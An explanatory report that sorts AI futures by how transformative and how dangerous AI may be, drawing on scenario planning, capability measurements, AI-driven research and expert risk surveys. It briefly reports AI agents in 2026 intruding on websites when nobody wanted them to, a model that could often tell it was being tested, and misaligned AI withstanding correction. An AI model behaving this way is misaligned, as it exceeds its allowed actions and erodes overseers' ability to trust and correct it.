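# Sorting AI futures by how transformative and how dangerous they are, and what each case implies for action

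## The two questions and the four quadrants

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort the possibilities by two questions: how much AI will change the world, and how dangerous it will be. Combining the answers gives four quadrants, and each calls for different work, from ordinary product regulation to an international halt on development. Most people who argue about AI policy assume answers to both questions without stating them, and people who assume different answers can still support the same policy.

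For example, on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay proposing a slowdown in AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. A slowdown, or a stricter pause, concerns only systems more powerful than today's. As Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, developers could stop building anything stronger tomorrow and people would keep using ChatGPT as they do now. Two well-known businessmen objected to the proposal within days.

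One was Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the collapse of the American mortgage market before 2008. "LLMs are not AI and won't be AGI", he wrote in a post quoted in am730's *沽注一擲原型｜Michael Burry質疑AI公司籲控制發展速度 目的為炒作IPO* (2026). (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind ChatGPT; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.) In his view, there is therefore nothing to slow down. His other three reasons concern the companies' motives. He thinks that a slowdown protects the leading companies from rivals who are catching up, that talk of dangerous power helps them sell shares, and that a deliberate slowdown would disguise one they cannot prevent. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* treats this as an allegation, not an established explanation, and adds that Anthropic had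 been warning of catastrophe for years. A self-serving warning can still be true, so only Burry's first reason bears on what AI will do.

The other was Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, whose chips run many of the leading AI models. Huang expects most companies to become AI-driven, with AI systems carrying out tasks automatically, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). He sees safety as a matter of careful engineering. He thinks companies should move as fast as they can, but stop to reassess if a product seems unready or they sense they are losing control of it. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Huang has a financial interest in the matter too. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on 14 September, when investors feared spending on AI might slow.

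Both men reject the slowdown, Burry because he doubts that the technology will amount to much, and Huang because he expects it to amount to a great deal and to go well. A single scale from optimist to pessimist hides this difference. Neither man much fears catastrophe, but they disagree sharply about how far the technology will go. On that question Huang is close to Amodei, whose proposal he opposes. The difference matters in practice because a run of AI discoveries in medicine would weaken Burry's case but not Huang's. Burry's view is also a reason to build fewer data centres, while Huang sells the chips that go into them.

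The confusion dates back at least to the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found that the letter's critics had "quite different reasons". The first he listed was that the signatories over-hyped the technology. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the letter also divided AI's critics.

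### The four quadrants

The first question is how large AI's effect on society will be. *Transformative AI* changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Limited AI* has a smaller effect, even if it is useful or disruptive. The second question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a future is *dangerous* if that probability is substantial. Each cell of the table contains one example.

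| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited** | AI becomes a standard office tool, like the spreadsheet. It raises productivity a little, and courts and regulators deal with the fraud and the faulty products. | AI never remakes the economy, but a small group uses it to design a pathogen that kills tens of millions of people. |
| **Transformative** | AI systems do most research and most office work, and they do what people ask of them. Politics turns on who receives the new wealth. | AI systems do most research, including research on AI. They pursue aims that nobody chose, and people permanently lose the power to correct them. |

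A future counts as "safe" here if it carries no substantial probability of catastrophe. A safe future could still include mass unemployment and bitter disputes over income, and many people would hate to live in it.

"Catastrophe" needs a definition wherever it appears, because people who warn of one often mean different events. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to 母 (2026), *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天*, a Chinese account of the dispute. In the same week his employee Evan Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI*. The world would recover from the first event. The second is an *existential catastrophe*, which means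 human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Someone who thinks the first likely and the second nearly impossible would put the same future in different columns, depending on which event "catastrophe" meant.

Burry belongs roughly in the limited and safe quadrant and Huang in the transformative and safe one, though predicting that most companies will run on AI is a somewhat weaker claim than predicting a new Industrial Revolution.

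### Scenarios and the two-by-two method

Each entry in the table is a *scenario*, a description of how the future could go, which need not carry a probability. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and events can prove it wrong. The Asian Productivity Organization's training manual *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2021) describes the difference as planning for a single future versus looking at a range of them. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which works until something large changes. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) repeats the resulting complaint from Pierre Wack, a founder of scenario planning at the oil company Shell, that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most, ahead of the shifts that "make whole strategies obsolete".

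Each quadrant includes every scenario that gives the same pair of answers, so it can have a sizeable probability even though each detailed scenario in it is very unlikely to happen exactly as described. Finding flaws in one story about AI and a pathogen therefore does little to rule out the limited and dangerous quadrant.

The two-by-two grid comes from scenario planning in business and government. Military planners had used scenarios for centuries before companies took them up, according to EBSCO's *Scenario Planning*. Shell finished its first formal round in November 1971 (Harvard Business Review, 2013), and Wack used the early scenarios to urge executives to give up their belief in an infinite supply of oil (Shell, 2013). The scenarios of 1973, the year of the oil shock, made the method well known. Strategy Room's *Shell 1973* says that Wack presented the shock as a possibility, with the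 same weight as the consensus forecast, and that he worked with two scenarios. The popular version of the story wrongly says that he predicted the shock and used four. The grid came later, from Peter Schwartz and the Global Business Network. Schwartz had led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s and founded the network in 1987 to bring the method to other organisations, according to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*. By 2011, about 65% of companies in a Bain survey expected to use scenario planning. Its purpose is to make people take seriously the futures they would rather ignore, and to help them find plans that work in several of them.

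In the version of this procedure that Mind Tools takes from the scenario planner L. Wilkinson, planners start with a focal question, such as what commercial life would be like worldwide in 2020 (Wilkinson's example, from 2000). They list the forces that bear on the question and set aside those whose course is more or less settled. They then reduce the remaining uncertainties to the two that matter most and draw these as axes at right angles.

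Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, has worked through an example on AI and jobs. His first axis combines how capable AI becomes with how fast the economy reorganises around it, because he thinks adoption is a bigger constraint than capability. His second runs from firms that use AI to do the same work more cheaply to firms that use it to do more. He calls the quadrant where change is fast and firms use AI to cut costs the Displacement Crisis, and the one where change is gradual and firms use it to do more the Augmentation Economy. He then watches for data points that favour one quadrant over another, which he calls "news from the future", and looks for a strategy that makes sense in all four. He advises business leaders to ask what their firm can do now that it could not do before, rather than how many people it can replace.

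The choice of axes affects which differences between futures a grid shows. None of O'Reilly's four futures contains anything like the event Hubinger fears, so a reader could work through the whole exercise without considering the question that divides Hubinger from Huang. A grid with danger as its second axis includes that question but groups together futures that a worker worried about wages would want to keep apart.

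### Worldviews, probabilities and kinds of harm

A quadrant is a set of possible futures, while a *worldview* is a person's expectations, values and loyalties. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen sorts the people in the AI debate into camps and warns that a person's camp is a poor guide to their exact beliefs. His account of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, shows why the distinction between quadrants and worldviews is useful. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible, and he now wants development to stop. He expected AI to be transformative throughout, but he changed his answer to the second question, about danger.

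People can also agree on the quadrant and still quarrel. Justen describes two groups who both expect powerful AI soon and fear that it will end badly. Many in one group see Anthropic as a hypocrite that builds what it warns against, while many in the other see it as a cautious company that may prevent disaster. Other critics of AI care more about bias and the treatment of workers today than about either group's fears. This is largely a difference in priorities, which the grid doesn't capture.

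Most careful people do not believe in one quadrant anyway. They spread their belief over all four, and *probability* is the measure of that belief. Nobody can rerun history and count the catastrophes, so a figure like Hubinger's 10% reports how confident he is. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Write T for transformative AI, L for limited AI and C for whichever catastrophe is in question. Since AI must turn out to be one or the other,

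P(C) = P(T) × P(C given T) + P(L) × P(C given L).

Suppose for simplicity that limited AI never causes a catastrophe. One person thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another puts these chances at 80% and 12.5%. Both arrive at an overall risk of 10%. The first person should most want to know whether AI will be transformative. The second is already fairly sure that it will be, and has more to learn from studying how safe such systems are.

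According to Dnews, Burry argued in his Substack newsletter that language models will never truly reason and that there is therefore nothing to fear, at least for now. He is claiming that P(T) is small, at least for the present kind of system. This leaves P(C given T) open, so he could consistently believe that a machine with real reasoning ability would be very dangerous. If Huang expects transformation, his 0% cannot be read the same way, because the overall probability can be zero only if P(C given T) is zero too.

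AI can cause harm in two main ways. *Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with a system that does what they ask. *Misalignment* is a system's failure to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend, and *alignment* is the work of getting it to pursue them. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network because a criminal told it to is being misused, while one that breaks in during some other task, when nobody wanted it to, is misaligned. am730 mentions several recent cases of AI systems getting out of control and intruding on websites. The remedies for misuse and misalignment differ and can even conflict, since an agent that follows instructions perfectly is also more useful to a criminal.

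Misalignment is also hard to test for. Rodriguez reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When a model can tell, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

An *intervention* is anything people do on purpose to improve the outcome, such as research, law, spending, advocacy or a pause. Its value depends on the quadrant. If AI is transformative and dangerous, a pause gives people time to make it safer. If AI is transformative and safe, the same pause delays cures and growth with no benefit. If AI is limited and safe, the pause mostly shelters the companies already in front, which is Burry's complaint. A *robust* intervention does acceptably well in every quadrant, though it may be best in none. In the second question, "danger" has to mean the danger without the intervention under discussion. Otherwise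 every successful intervention would move the world into the safe column and look like wasted effort afterwards.

People who answer both questions the same way can still disagree about an intervention. At a DealBook panel on AGI in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His objection is to what enforcement would require, so someone who shared all of Hendrycks's fears could still raise it.

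Both axes are continuous. AI could add a little to economic growth or multiply it many times over, and the probability of catastrophe can take any value from zero to one. The four quadrants are therefore a simplification. Writers disagree about where to draw the line on each axis, and their choices are partly a matter of convenience. Two futures in the same quadrant may differ far more than two that fall just either side of a line, so an argument that treats the lines as real breaks can go wrong.

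## How transformative AI might be

The Industrial Revolution became the usual yardstick for AI's effect in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky was preparing to make AI a priority at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether AI could match them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left a lot to judgement, he added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

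- It could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of a human worker.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

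Neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, machines could have the ability to do most jobs even if laws kept them from doing those jobs. Both definitions are also broader than AGI, since a system that speeds up a few important sciences could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change compared with what people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

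By 2019, looser uses of "transformative" had become common. Deloitte was writing that AI was transforming finance, while Karnofsky meant something on the scale of the steam age. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore split the term into three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and money it had. The levels differ in how much of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

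- *Narrowly transformative* AI permanently changes one domain, such as war or education. The historical example is nuclear weapons, which changed how great powers deal with each other but had much less effect on the rest of life.
- *Transformative* AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity is one sign of it.
- *Radically transformative* AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, such as income and health, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

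Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" more broadly than Karnofsky does. They would apply it to an AI as important as electricity, which falls short of his threshold. The grid uses Karnofsky's threshold, so its transformative row matches their "radically transformative" level, and their other two levels count as limited AI. They also point out that no single invention clearly caused a radically transformative change. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but historians disagree about how much change it caused on its own. AI may differ from earlier inventions because one underlying method produces a whole cluster of technologies.

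### Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale

The election forecaster Nate Silver offers a finer scale in his book *On the Edge*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Like the Richter scale for earthquakes, Silver's scale is logarithmic, so each level stands for ten times the force of the level below, and events become about ten times rarer with each level. A scale with equal steps that was long enough to include electricity would squeeze all the minor inventions together at the bottom. The levels below 6 run from a half-formed thought in the shower to a successful brand of crisps.

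| Level | What it stands for | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading technology of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
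| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

The Industrial Revolution is at level 9 in the version of the scale that the Forecasting Research Institute gives its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of several hundred specialists. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the panel's question listed it with the printing press as a "technology of the millennium". Transformative AI therefore starts at roughly level 9.

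Nuclear weapons show how much the scales can differ. Silver puts them near the top because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put them on their lowest level because they changed only a few areas of life. Silver's choice is a problem for a grid that measures danger on a separate axis, because a technology can then rate as highly transformative simply for being dangerous.

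Silver's chart covers several possible levels for AI, each with its own spread of good and bad outcomes, and marks a threshold that AI has already passed. Mowshowitz thinks that threshold is too low. Writing when GPT-4 was the standard, he considered 8.0 certain even without major improvements, and expected about 8.5 from the improvements he was confident of. He calls this the "AI-fizzle" world, in which AI is only as big as the internet. He thinks any substantial advance beyond GPT-5-level models would take AI to at least 9 and then almost immediately to 10, because such systems could help build others smarter than people. If he is right, a future that stops at level 9 is very unlikely, and the transformative row consists almost entirely of its most extreme cases. Many of his readers were more cautious, and only 45% of those who answered his poll thought GPT-5-level models would be enough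 for level 8.

The phrase "AI-Fizzle" comes from Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. A definition on the forum LessWrong describes it as a future in which AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution. The definition is unclear about AI whose effect is larger than the computer revolution's but smaller than the industrial revolution's, which counts as limited under the threshold used here.

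### Growth and doubling times

Economic growth offers a more measurable test. Researchers often turn Karnofsky's definition into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in growth, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of its text, and the human authors checked the facts and citations.)

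If an economy grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 2.1 times as large |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.8 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 times as large |

Someone who works from 20 to 65 would see the economy double about twice at 3% annual growth, six times at 10% and seventeen times at 30%. If 3% is normal, only the 30% case passes the tenfold test. But 10% growth sustained over a working life would change most institutions, so the test may be too strict. It can also miss an AI that keeps growth at 3% when it would otherwise have fallen to 1%, because growth would not appear to accelerate. Output is also a poor measure of power. An AI that gave one government permanent control over everyone else could meet Karnofsky's definition through surveillance alone, even in a stagnant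 economy.

An economy that doubles every year or two is hard to picture, partly because planning rules, retraining and politics all take time. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* avoids these obstacles by imagining an economy on the asteroid Ceres. Ten thousand robots land there in 2055 and double their number every year, reaching ten million by 2065. They then double every six months and reach ten trillion by 2075. Its author doubts that such growth is imminent, and usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects, but sees a strong case for level 10 AI within 50 years. The essay also argues that growth has been speeding up for two thousand years, though one reader replied that world output since 1950 looks like steady growth on a logarithmic chart.

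### Capability, use and a changed society

Part of the disagreement over dates comes from people predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A *capability* exists once some system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when the capability is part of widely used products and routines. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states on a large scale. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the transformation. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

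The gaps between stages can be long. American factories began to use electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and because capable AI could help with its own adoption. But fast sign-ups show only that the deployment stage has shortened, and much of the delay with electricity came after the first factories had adopted it.

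AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave very different dates for different events. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year gap may come from the wording, since asking about the same event in different ways can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

The definitions of transformative AI also refer to different stages. Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages is about capability, since the AI only has to be able to do the work at a reasonable cost. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution, the tenfold growth test and Silver's upper levels are all about a changed society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by the potential for change, so a technology could qualify before it has changed anything.

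### Two test cases

Electricity is a useful test case for a definition of "transformative" because people agree that it mattered. A second test case is an AI that proves important new theorems while economic growth barely changes.

| Definition | Electricity | Theorem-proving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's comparison with the Industrial Revolution | Falls short | Falls short, unless the theorems lead to a technology that drives a transition |
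| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Transformative, the middle level | Narrowly transformative at most |
| Silver's scale | 8 | Perhaps 6, since everyday life hardly changes |
| Tenfold faster growth | No | No |
| Stage reached | Changed society | Capability |

An AI as important as electricity would therefore count as limited, even though electricity changed nearly every part of daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that getting rid of electricity now would probably cause a catastrophic number of deaths. The limited row includes futures that most people would call revolutionary, such as one in which AI is "the new electricity."

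The theorem-proving AI is close to a real case. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance by 2040 of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In late 2026, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentioned a claimed proof of one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, which someone had produced with Anthropic's model Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Even if the proof holds, it is evidence only about capability. Mathematicians can check a proof at a desk, but a new drug or reactor needs years of experiments, so success in mathematics may not carry over to the sciences that drive growth.

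### Capability in late 2026

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures capability by a *time horizon*. It times people on a set of tasks, most in software, and finds the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

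Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

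METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. METR's staff found none of the new AI tests the models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the result. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction.

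Results from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. So OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time at tasks of a few hours, while METR's tests give a horizon of about a week, at least ten times as long.

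In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this gap and data from Google that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He says that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, and that the gap has been growing. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Still, Karnofsky's test concerns whole jobs, and most jobs are more like OpenAI's messy daily work than a benchmark.

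### AI research done by AI

If AI speeds up AI research, today's trends could steepen. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on the company's own index of benchmark scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considers this share very uncertain. The true acceleration could be smaller, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

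Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the evidence would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. OpenAI's figures point to a smaller change. Its similar internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while the research group Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024.

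Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power.

For now, AI mostly assists the researchers. OpenAI still credits people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. Karnofsky's test for scientific work requires AI that could do all of it unaided, and neither company has shown that. AI may be close to passing the test, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that,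 by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors without people) is less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

### Adoption, money and forecasts

There is much less evidence for a changed society. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. That would be fast adoption, but helping with a fifth of working hours is far less than being able to do work worth half of all wages.

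Companies and investors are betting on more. Second Thoughts puts spending on data centres and equipment for AI at $450–500 billion in 2025, a figure its author got from two AI models. That is about fifteen times the Apollo programme's peak yearly spending, but less than half a percent of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster sale. Customers' current spending on AI and investors' hopes for future earnings could both be very high even if AI is only as important as the internet, so neither revenue nor share prices can be used to distinguish level 8 from level 9.

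The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on how large AI's impact will be by 2040, measured on Silver's scale. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Adding levels 9 and 10 puts P(T), the probability of transformative AI, at roughly 35% for the experts and 31% for the superforecasters. Both figures only cover the period to 2040, so the probability that AI *ever* becomes transformative must be at least as high.

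Over nine months the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The general public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The panel expects AGI later than many people in the industry do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. To count as AGI, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a less demanding definition, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

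The panel may also be too cautious about capability. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 80% of software tasks lasting 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. Experts who underestimated capability could still be right that society will change slowly, because the forecast for 2040 depends just as much on how quickly people adopt the technology.

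## How dangerous AI might be, and how danger depends on transformation

The grid's other axis is danger, a word people use to mean how bad an outcome would be, how probable it is, or whether anyone could undo it. A flood of convincing fake videos is very probable, but a society could recover from it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be far worse, but the survivors could still rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship might kill fewer people than the pandemic, but by definition nobody could reverse it.

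Surveys often blur how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for AI that lets dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can worry people because it is especially disastrous or because it is especially likely, and the answers don't show which. The higher figure for false information is therefore no evidence that researchers think deepfakes would do more damage than an engineered virus.

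Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* scores each scenario separately on how likely it is to happen and how likely it is to end in existential catastrophe if it does. It rates war as moderately plausible and very severe, and global totalitarianism as less plausible but also severe. "Decay", in which AI weakens institutions and infrastructure without any single disaster, is the most plausible of the three and the least severe, because it has no obvious path to a permanent loss. Martin says that the scores rest on intuition, so their exact values mean little. Scoring likelihood and severity separately is still useful, because a likely but recoverable event may matter mostly for making other disasters more likely.

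Reversibility also affects when people have to act. Governments usually write safety rules after an accident, which works if people are still able to write them after the disaster.

### Sources of danger

AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. Whether each one requires transformative AI depends largely on the size of the catastrophe.

*Misuse* can be dangerous even if AI isn't transformative. An AI that helps a small group design a pathogen could be useless for most other work. Martin counts bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term risks, because they depend heavily on software and more people could get hold of them, and puts nanoweapons and weapons in orbit much further off. The best figures come from a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts gave estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons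 and then revised. In late 2025 the 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21% on average, assuming no new safety measures. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Few people expect a new Industrial Revolution by 2030, so most of that 21% presumably comes from limited AI.

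*Misalignment*, at least in its milder forms, doesn't need transformative AI either. The AI agents that intruded on websites in 2026 were misaligned, and society continued much as before. The same experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe on this scale by 2030. But to cause an existential catastrophe, a misaligned AI would have to withstand everyone who tried to correct it, and an AI that could do that could almost certainly transform society too.

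An *accident* is an ordinary failure, such as a fault or misjudgement, in a system that nobody intends to use for harm. Even simple software can cause one. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) lists factory robots that crushed workers, a self-driving Uber that dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm, and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped knock about 9% off the Dow Jones index for 36 minutes. None of these came close to a catastrophe. A much larger accident would require AI to be in charge of something that millions of people depend on, such as a power grid or a nuclear warning system. That depends on where people install AI, and even a fairly weak system could cause such an accident.

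AI can contribute to *concentration of power* without being transformative, but making that concentration permanent would require transformative AI. Governments already use facial recognition and automated censorship against their critics. But every ruler so far has also needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that could replace them all would remove this check. It would also qualify as transformative under Karnofsky's test, which is based on how many jobs AI could do.

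The *gradual loss of human influence* depends most on how transformative AI is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the definition by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who describe several systems in society "each individually moving away from human influence and control". This could happen without an AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Saeri and colleagues summarise an argument that economies and states currently need people's labour, thought and consent, which gives people influence because they can strike, stop buying or vote a government out. If AI supplied the labour and the thought, these threats would lose their force. Limited AI could start this process but could hardly complete it while most work still needed people.

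The probabilities for separate sources of risk can't simply be added up. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the probabilities of 24 risks, and the estimates were 10% or more for 18 of them. Some of the risks overlap, since an AI that helps to make a bioweapon fits under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", and one catastrophe could have several causes. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the risks would happen.

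### What surveys find

Two other surveys help show the range of estimates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about catastrophe, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters about human extinction, and Grace and colleagues summarise that study.

| Survey | Who answered | Event caused by AI | By | Probability |
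|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | AI experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
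| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Most of the range in the estimates comes from the size of the event. For the same technology, the panel gave 62% to an event that kills at least 50 people and 2% to one that kills at least about 800 million. The effect is just as strong when the date is the same. For 2030, Saeri and colleagues got 21.5% for a catastrophe with at least a million deaths, while the Forecasting Research Institute got 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity, even assuming rapid progress. The two groups of experts also differ, so the death threshold may not explain the whole gap.

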